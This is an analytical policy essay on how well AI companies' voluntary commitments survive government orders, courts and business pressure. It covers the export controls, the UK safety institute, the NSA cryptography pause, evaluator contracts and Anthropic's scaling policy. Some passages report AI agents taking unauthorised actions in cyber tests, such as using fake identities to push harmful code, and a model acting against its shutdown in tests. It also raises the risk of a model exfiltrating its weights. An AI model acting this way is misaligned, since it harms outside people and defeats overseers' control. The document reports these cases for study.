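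The directive also affected OpenAI, which had received no such letter. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

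OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, since it was already discussing its releases with the government and described the limited preview as the best way to reach a wider launch soon. But it made the decision while its main competitor's top models were off the market, and it could see what might happen if it refused. When Kessler was asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

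The framework was due on 1 August but was not public that day. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers, but this reason hardly applies to the rules on who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of these points within 30 days. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models that anyone can download.

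The case for letting the government intervene is still strong. Anthropic had said Mythos was too dangerous for general use, and a company about to sell shares has a financial reason to decide its safeguards are ready. Officials may also know about threats they cannot disclose to a developer. Anthropic accepted much of this in its statement on the night of the shutdown, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

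The Center for American Progress, which is generally hostile to the administration, also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It worries more that officials now have the discretion to hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, or to choose which organisations get early access, without explaining why. Commerce imposed the June controls on a company that the president had publicly attacked in February. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but outsiders have no published standard they can use to check his denial.

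## Limits on outside testing and on publishing findings

The Commerce Department cited its legal authority for the June export directive, so lawyers could at least dispute whether that authority was sufficient. Later in 2026, outsiders did not get access to a model and to research results, although no order had been published. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to British government testers before its release, and AI companies reportedly paused cryptography work at the NSA's request. Independent evaluators gained more access to the companies, but under contracts that limit what the evaluators may publish.

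### What Anthropic had promised about outside testing

Anthropic's formal promises on outside testing were loose. At the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, it and other developers agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, in which developers promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or "their home governments" (for Anthropic, the US government). An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy also committed it to seek feedback on its safety reports from outside experts, but did not name them.

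According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around its safeguards, and Anthropic changed the safeguards in response. Anthropic was describing past work, not promising the same access to future models.

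### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not received the model for testing before launch, although comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before release, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

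British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, and saw Anthropic as aligning itself with the Trump administration. That suspicion is unconfirmed. The Commerce Department had lifted its export controls two months earlier, so no publicly known order stopped Anthropic from sharing the model. The September reports contained no evidence of a private request either, and no explanation from Anthropic.

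One possible reason is a safety incident. In August AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one test that Ticong describes, an agent used made-up identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, which a human rejected. AISI had turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards for these tests. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. But a general worry about testing would not explain why American testers received the new model, unless they ran different kinds of tests.

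Anthropic may simply have applied its access list. Ticong reports that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that Anthropic was working to expand access. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 similarly and still let AISI test it.

Later reporting makes American involvement somewhat more plausible. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models or connect them with AISI, so his report is not evidence about Mythos 5.1.

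Even without a secret request, the two governments had unequal power to secure access. Washington could enforce Anthropic's promise of early access by reimposing the June export controls. Britain had no law requiring access, only an established practice. An institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said of the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The GPT-6 Astra tests are evidence against a general American boycott, at least in September.

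The exclusion also left people outside Britain with less information. In April AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If only American agencies test a model and keep their results secret, the public learns much less. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, so tests of Mythos 5.1 can help show what attackers might do if they got past Fable's safeguards.

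Anthropic's own tests suggest that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The newer model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for the older one, though Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. An independent check before launch would have been useful for this kind of claim. AISI could still test the model later, but customers would already be using it by then.

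Anthropic departed from a practice that others had come to rely on when it left AISI out, but it did not break any of the promises described above. It could do this without notice because it had never promised to continue the practice.

### Policies on disclosing vulnerabilities

AI companies must also decide what to publish about security flaws that their models find in other people's systems. OpenAI's policy, published in June 2025, is to tell the software's maker privately first. It sets no deadline for going public because complex flaws may take a long time to repair. OpenAI reserves the right to publish when it thinks the public interest requires it. Anthropic's policy for flaws found by Claude normally gives the maker 90 days before public disclosure, and allows more time after a repair before Anthropic publishes the technical details.

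These policies suit ordinary software bugs, which the software's maker can fix. A weakness in the mathematics behind a widely used encryption method is harder to handle, because thousands of organisations may have built the method into their products and replacing it can take years. A 90-day deadline for publication would expose most of them, while an open-ended delay could leave them unaware that they need to replace it.

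Anthropic published some cryptographic attacks in full before December. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publication let other cryptographers check the work. The HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone with the code can run it and see whether it recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme. On 30 November Anthropic also published findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

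The companies kept a separate set of discoveries secret. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither they nor the government identified the affected standards. The difference in treatment follows a sensible rule of publishing attacks that threaten nothing in use and withholding those that might. Neither company had clearly promised in its policy to publish the second kind.

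### The NSA's request to pause research

On 3 December the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. By the next day, nobody involved had publicly confirmed or denied the request, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

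Three days later, Reuters' sources went further and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused such work at the agency's request, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had held back such work since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, however, writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. If Anthropic did pause in October, either it had already finished the lattice research it published on 30 November, or the pause covered only some of its work.

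In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are not "an immediate threat to the public". They had reported the weaknesses to the government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not announce, confirm or deny a pause in the statement.

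They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". Withholding the methods makes it harder for attackers to repeat the work. It is less obvious how withholding the dates protects anyone, though a date might hint at which model made a discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported what they found.

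Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request. The NSA also used persuasion in the early 1980s, when some academics voluntarily sent it their cryptography papers for review before publication. An AI company can refuse such a request too, but after the June directive it would have to consider what other departments might do to its products.

The agency is now considering stricter rules, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. The companies had already chosen to report their discoveries, so the second rule would make that reporting mandatory. Reuters could not establish whether the government intends the rules to be compulsory or who would enforce them.

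Sam Altman said on a podcast that officials were right to decide for themselves "who sees what when." The joint statement, by contrast, cited with approval the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI wants the government to control access to results but not to halt the research.

A pause could also weaken the companies' own safety testing. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. If the pause covers those tests, a company might release a model without knowing whether it can help break a common cipher. The companies have not explained which work the pause covers. Both say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but such safeguards are hard to design without measuring what the models can do.

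### Whether to slow the research or only the disclosure

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose flaws carefully but not slow their work. She accepts that researchers who find a flaw in a system already in use should give defenders time to respond, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues that people can trust a cipher only because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If researchers stop looking, the flaws remain, and mathematicians elsewhere may find them first. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. The article discloses this commercial interest, and her argument does not depend on it.

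The best argument for a pause is that it might prevent a dangerous method from being developed and then stolen. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could take the American companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. He reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

How much protection the pause gives depends largely on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. If Chinese researchers are really 90 days behind and working on the same problems, they could catch up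 by early March, before many organisations have moved. These dates are rough, because a general lead in AI may not mean an equal lead in code-breaking. They still suggest that a pause by a few American companies cannot protect everyone who is slow to move, and that warning organisations to move matters more than the pause.

The NSA gave that warning on 2 December, when it urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems. Johnson says the accompanying secrecy left an "information vacuum" that people online filled with rumours that common encryption methods were completely broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed but could not share all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic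 curve cryptography, which protect web traffic and online banking, could be at risk.

Naming the affected methods would help defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also tell attackers where to look. A reasonable compromise would be to name the methods once the most important systems have stopped using them, and to announce the planned date now. As of 5 December, the companies had not given a date.

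On present evidence, Goldwasser has the better argument about research in general. Addressing the risk of theft by restricting access and improving security does less harm than stopping work that defenders need. Officials may know of a threat that would justify a short pause on one line of research, but they have not made that case in public.

### What evaluators may publish

Non-government evaluators can tell the public what a company would rather keep quiet, if their contracts allow it. OpenAI says on its external testing page that it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. That statement describes access to models but doesn't specify what evaluators may say afterwards.

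METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has often had to accept tight limits. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. It received a "railfree" version of the model and the raw text of its reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation (METR, 2026). METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post.

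For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company before the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so a company cannot withhold fees, but it can refuse future access. METR has also evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. It can publish those evaluations more freely, but it lacks the internal information that a cooperating developer can supply.

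Both American companies offered better terms in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

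| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or reject the post | Only what OpenAI accepts, along with METR's note that OpenAI had this power |
| METR's staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Require narrow redactions | METR's overall judgement, even if unfavourable, perhaps without some of the evidence |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Redact confidential information and request delays | Findings within the agreed scope, perhaps with larger gaps or after a model's release |

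The right to publish without a veto matters most when the findings are bad. Under the June terms, OpenAI could have stopped an embarrassing report, and readers might never have known it existed. Anthropic's October terms at least allow METR to tell the public that it found a serious problem.

Redactions can still remove the facts that readers need to judge the conclusion. The word "confidential" could cover much more than "narrow" suggests, since almost everything an embedded assessor sees is confidential in the ordinary sense. How much OpenAI can cut therefore depends on how its contracts define "confidential". An evaluator can reduce the problem by showing where it relied on non-public material. METR did this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for which it had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a risk report. Readers could see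 which conclusions drew on non-public evidence, although they could not check the passages themselves.

OpenAI can request a delay but not impose one, so an assessor can presumably refuse, though it may hesitate if it wants the company to renew the agreement. A delay of a few weeks could make a warning about a new model useless to customers deciding at launch whether to adopt it, though it does little harm to a study of long-term trends.

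Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators place inside large banks. METR's position is weaker, because it is there by agreement, whereas a bank cannot lawfully send its examiners away. But it is better for the public, because US bank examiners generally keep their findings secret. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the October terms are not a general promise of openness.

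These contracts improve on the June terms, and neither company appears to have broken an earlier promise by keeping some control over publication. The contracts' limits would matter most for discoveries like the cryptographic ones. If METR's staff at Anthropic learned of such a weakness, Anthropic could not veto a report that mentioned it, but it could probably justify redacting the name of the affected method. The public might then know that a serious weakness existed but not which systems to replace.

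## What decided whether a commitment held

Because the seven cases involve different kinds of promise, the table applies the same five questions to one commitment from each. In the retention case, the commitment was a safety rule under pressure from business customers.

| Commitment | Exception in the promise? | Did the company hold what the outsider wanted? | Could it comply narrowly? | Time and forum to object | Cost of refusing | Result |
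|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delete chats within 30 days | Yes, for legal duties | Yes, except under ZDR | Probably, but it made no firm offer | Four months, then two judges | Contempt of court | Deletion stopped for 136 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: give police data only on legal process or in an emergency | Yes, those two | Yes | Yes, one account at a time | Can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a demand | Contempt of court | Kept, but OpenAI now volunteers reports more readily |
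| Character.AI: not sell personal data | Yes, for a sale of the business | Yes | Yes, by leaving out children's accounts | Eight weeks in bankruptcy court | Less money for creditors | Undecided on 5 December 2026 |
| Anthropic: keep prompts for 30 days to catch attackers | None for business customers | Yes, the logs | Yes, by letting customers store the logs | About 12 weeks, no court | Loss of large customers | Softened for eligible customers |
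| Anthropic: no Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | None | Only its consent; the Pentagon already ran Claude | It offered exceptions, which the Pentagon rejected | Three days, with courts only afterwards | The contract and a supply chain label | Kept |
| Anthropic: decide itself when to withdraw a model, with 60 days' notice | None for government orders | Yes, it ran the models | Not on the day | Hours, and no quick forum | Criminal and civil penalties | Fable 5 gone for almost 19 days |
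| Anthropic: let the UK's institute test models before release (a practice, never a firm promise) | Wording loose throughout | Yes | Unknown | No known order to contest | Unknown | Lapsed for Mythos 5.1 |

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, and the sample is biased because it excludes promises that nobody challenged. Comparing pairs of cases that differ mainly in one respect still gives some idea of what mattered.

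### Exceptions and possession

OpenAI's deletion promise had an exception for legal duties, while Anthropic's promise of notice before retiring a model had no exception for government orders. Neither promise held, so the difference did not help the people relying on them. Anthropic did keep the two Pentagon restrictions, which had no exceptions.

Whether the company held the data explains more of the outcomes. Magistrate Judge Wang's May 2025 order to OpenAI comes close to a controlled comparison, since it covered ordinary API customers but not those with zero data retention, at the same company on the same day. Possession does not fully explain the order, however, because Wang also exempted ChatGPT Enterprise chats, which OpenAI did hold.

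Keeping no record of what customers type into a model helps a company protect their privacy, but makes it harder to enforce limits on how they use the model. Anthropic held no record of what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it could not check whether the military obeyed the two bans.

### Narrow compliance, time and the cost of refusing

The export directive shows why a narrow way to comply matters. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it shut everyone out. Some customers got Mythos 5 back early only because Commerce Secretary Lutnick accepted a list of approved organisations. But a narrow option works only if one side offers it and the other accepts. OpenAI made no firm offer in January 2025 to set deleted chats aside, and the Pentagon rejected the exceptions Anthropic proposed.

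Access to a court helped developers less than time to negotiate did. Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's label left it with one designation struck down and another upheld. Its negotiation over the export directive restored both models within three weeks, in exchange for new promises to the government. Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's objections twice, but the company negotiated an end to the blanket preservation duty. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, time mainly helped the state attorneys general, because the company wanted the sale.

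Anthropic gave way to its business customers but not to the Pentagon, and the cost of refusing doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Businesses provide most of its revenue, and the Pentagon agreement was small by comparison. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon even though Defense Secretary Hegseth had also threatened the supply chain label, which was far more expensive than losing the agreement. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic could redesign the retention rule and keep most of its purpose, while no redesign would have preserved a ban on autonomous weapons under a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's leaders may also have cared more about the bans.

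Whether the company holds the data is therefore the best guide to whether a privacy promise will survive, and outsiders can often check this in a contract or a technical design. For promises about use and release, the outcome depended on what the company stood to lose by refusing and how much loss its leaders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot observe in advance how much leaders will accept.

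### A collision that has not happened yet

The same questions apply to a promise that no court has tested. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights allows it to bring a retired model back.

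Anthropic gave four reasons for its pledge. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved badly to avoid being shut down and replaced, and a less final retirement might discourage this. The most speculative reason is that models might have interests that matter morally. The pledge mentions no exception for court orders.

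Under Section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court's final judgment can order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. In its original complaint against OpenAI, the New York Times asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its work. A similar claim against Anthropic would bring the court's power into conflict with the pledge.

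A copyright owner would first have to persuade the court that the weights are an infringing copy or a means of making one. Two European courts disagreed on a similar point in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the American judge found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. The settlement therefore required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

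If a court ordered destruction, Anthropic would clearly still have the weights, because it pledged to keep them. But it would have far more time than it had under the export directive, probably years of litigation followed by an appeal. It could also propose a narrower remedy, because the statute allows dispositions other than destruction. Keeping a sealed offline copy that nobody could run without the court's permission would stop further infringement and allow the model to be revived later. The copyright owner might object that an unlawful copy would still exist. For a model already out of service, the sealed copy looks like the better outcome, because money can compensate an author but nobody can restore deleted weights.

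A settlement may threaten Anthropic's pledge to preserve old model weights more than a court order would. A copyright owner could demand the weights as part of a deal, and Anthropic might agree because a retired model earns little. Users who wanted the model preserved would have no obvious right to object.

*On model weight preservation* gives a different reason to break the pledge. If an AI became so dangerous that Anthropic had to shut it down at once, keeping its weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the AI might get them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should not honour the pledge in that situation, and should not have made it if the situation is plausible. One reply is that Anthropic could keep such weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox. That would address most of the worry about escape, but a thief with access to the site could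 still steal them.

Anthropic has so far kept its promise to preserve model weights. Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full retirement process, was retired on 5 January 2026, and paying users can still access it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. That access goes beyond the pledge, which covers only storage. But Anthropic described preserving weights as a low-cost first step, so its record is little evidence of what it would do if keeping them became expensive.

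### Promises that nobody forced a company to break

Companies also fall short of their commitments without outside pressure. The best measurement of this concerns promises made to the White House. In 2023, 15 AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they looked for evidence published by the company itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each pair separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

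The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies rule that out.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let a federal institute test their models.

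These scores measure published evidence, not conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, although most of the commitments did not require publication. Other scoring choices were generous. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, and Meta got the point for protecting children although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Some of the vaguest promises, such as "advancing privacy", are hard to fail.

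The companies had no public evidence for about 224 of the 480 items. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may sometimes lack the authority to publish what it has shared with a government, but that could account for only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap can be explained without a court order or ministerial letter.

The clearest case of a company choosing to reverse a commitment came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. It said Anthropic would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved several stricter ones, including protection of its weights against theft by states, to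 a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced them with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) said that three problems together led to the change. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger level, particularly in biology, so the levels did not produce the agreement about risk that the company had hoped for. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a policy institute, that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible.

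Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company also reasoned that unilateral commitments make little sense while competitors are "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, had spent about a year pushing for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid promise helps only if its writers predict the future well. Otherwise it can make the right action harder, or lead staff to satisfy the letter of a rule they think unreasonable. He also saw a perverse incentive in the old policy, which put pressure on the people assessing risk because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered a pause of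 years.

Critics were angrier about the broken promise than about the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that admitting the change early was better than quietly ignoring the old rule later. But he argues that people relied on that rule and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to a mast". Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he still held the company accountable for having made the promise.

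It is disputed whether Anthropic's commitment to pause was a promise at all. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Sophie Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post wrote that people had made career decisions based on the commitment. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specific examples. Despite the footnote, senior employees had publicly defended the pause conditions as clear, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

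Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, were at first hostile to the revision but came to mildly favour it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, though they worry that competitors will weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. Their judgement of the options Anthropic had in 2026 is reasonable, but it does not excuse the company for letting people believe in 2023 that the commitment was stronger than it was.

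Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause on the same day that Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on Claude. The company refused the ultimatum two days later. There is no sign that the two decisions were connected. Anthropic dropped a commitment about what it would do about future models and kept one that concerned a current contract. Mowshowitz likewise has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will take a stand later.

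Later events partly support him. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although it was no longer committed to doing so. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation, which resembles the old policy. He said the next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than Anthropic had reached, so training had to wait.

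The delay followed months of criticism, including a statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The delay did not obviously hurt investors, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Anthropic paused even though it had already dropped its promise to do so, which suggests that neither making nor dropping a written commitment was a good guide to its conduct.

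An override usually produces an order, letter or contract that others can read and contest, and the company does not choose when it happens. A company reverses a commitment when it finds the promise too burdensome, often before anything has tested it, and the main account of the reasons is the company's own. On the evidence here, reversals and plain failures to deliver are at least as common as overrides, so anyone deciding how far to trust a commitment should worry about them as well as overrides.

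### The argument against relying on self-governance

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A voluntary commitment is useful to outsiders only if it helps them predict what the company will do.
2. Courts, governments and large customers can change what the company does.
3. The company often cannot foresee when they will do so, or how.
4. Commitments alone therefore cannot carry the weight of protecting the public.

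A commitment can do good even if it doesn't reliably predict what a company will do. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for weapons work, because many departments had to cooperate on a goal that the company would have been embarrassed to miss. Similar company frameworks also became the basis for laws in California and New York. The first premise is therefore too strong as stated. But these benefits come from the work companies do to keep a promise and from the laws that copy it. Someone deciding today whether to confide in a chatbot, or whether a model is safe to release, still needs to know what the company will do.

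Even if overrides are rare, a single one can affect most or all of a developer's customers. Government requests for conversations affect only a tiny share of OpenAI's users, but one discovery order stopped deletion for almost every consumer account outside the business plans, and one letter led to every customer losing access to a model. When a promise concerns dangerous uses, even one failure could do serious harm.

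Many overrides serve good purposes. The New York Times needed evidence that only OpenAI had, and police may need a suspect's chats to stop a killing. This is a strong reason not to want promises that nothing can override, but good purposes don't make it easier to predict whether a promise will hold.

Outsiders can also push a company back towards its promises. Eight states are suing OpenAI partly over its pledge of computing power for safety research, and Lutnick made the return of Fable 5 depend on Anthropic's undertakings. Legal enforcement can be slow, as it was against OkCupid, and a company can reduce its exposure by turning commitments into goals, as Anthropic did in February. Amodei himself now wants more than promises. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he has called for a federal safety law that sets a minimum and leaves companies liable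 for harm they cause through carelessness.

Companies foresee overrides in general, since they write exceptions for legal duties into their policies, but they did not foresee the form some overrides would take. In 2024, few people would have expected the government to use a supply chain law against an American developer for its contract terms, or to use export rules to withdraw a model three days after its release. An exception for legal duties would have covered the withdrawal but given customers no idea how likely it was. Companies did foresee police warrants, which are routine enough that OpenAI publishes a procedure for them and counts them twice a year.

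Binding rules can also fail to hold. Wang's preservation order applied even where privacy laws might require deletion, and the assurance about licensing in President Trump's executive order did not prevent the export directive. Legislatures can also repeal the laws they pass. Trusting statutes completely is therefore the same mistake as trusting voluntary commitments completely.

Officials who want to set aside a statutory duty normally have to cite another legal power, which someone can dispute in court or in Congress, whereas a company can replace its policy by publishing a new one. Anthropic issued three more versions of its scaling policy in the three months after version 3.0.

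A regulator can also have powers that no voluntary commitment provides. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI. It rates the accountability of American medical-device regulation as strong because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device is sold, collects reports of harm and can order a recall. Rost calls voluntary commitments by AI companies the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one person's judgement, and most of the medical devices are far simpler than Claude or ChatGPT. Rost includes voluntary commitments because they govern the most capable models, which is also a good reason not to dismiss them.

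The conclusion is strongest where a broken promise would harm people who had no part in negotiating it and cannot check whether it is kept, as with limits on weapons or testing before release. It is much weaker for a bank that has negotiated where its prompts are stored, because the bank can read its contract, inspect its own storage and switch providers.

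## How commitments can be designed to survive

An AI company can make its promises harder to override by holding less data, signing stricter contracts, wording its public promises more precisely or letting outsiders check its conduct. Legislators can also turn a promise into a legal duty. Each of these measures is effective against only some overrides.

### Holding no data, or no keys

A company has nothing readable to hand over or sell if it deletes conversations immediately or if only the customer holds the encryption key. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer monitoring systems for business customers take a similar approach by keeping the logs in the customer's own storage.

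Apple's experience in Britain shows how a government can get around this protection. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains that Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional iCloud setting, keeps the keys on users' own devices. Apple therefore cannot read the protected content, even in response to a lawful request. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sent Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order that makes a company change its service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February, and on 24 February Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in the UK. Existing users would get time to switch it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

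Observers disagree about whether Apple obeyed. The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, describes the withdrawal of ADP as a refusal in its *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), while The Record concludes that Apple effectively complied. Both descriptions are partly right. The order covered iCloud users worldwide, according to a court filing reported by Computer Weekly, and Apple says it has never built a backdoor into any product. But without ADP, Apple holds the keys to more of its British users' data, so British authorities can obtain that data with a warrant.

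Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that the Home Office issued a new order aimed at British users later in 2025. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge that October. On 4 August, the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) announced that Apple had since filed a second complaint and that the tribunal would hold a hearing in September on how to manage the claims.

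Encryption protected Apple's users from a demand for data, but authorities could still demand that Apple change the product. Chatbots are more exposed than storage services, because a model normally has to process each prompt in readable form on the developer's servers. Zero data retention therefore depends on the company not recording the data it processes, and an authority might order it to start.

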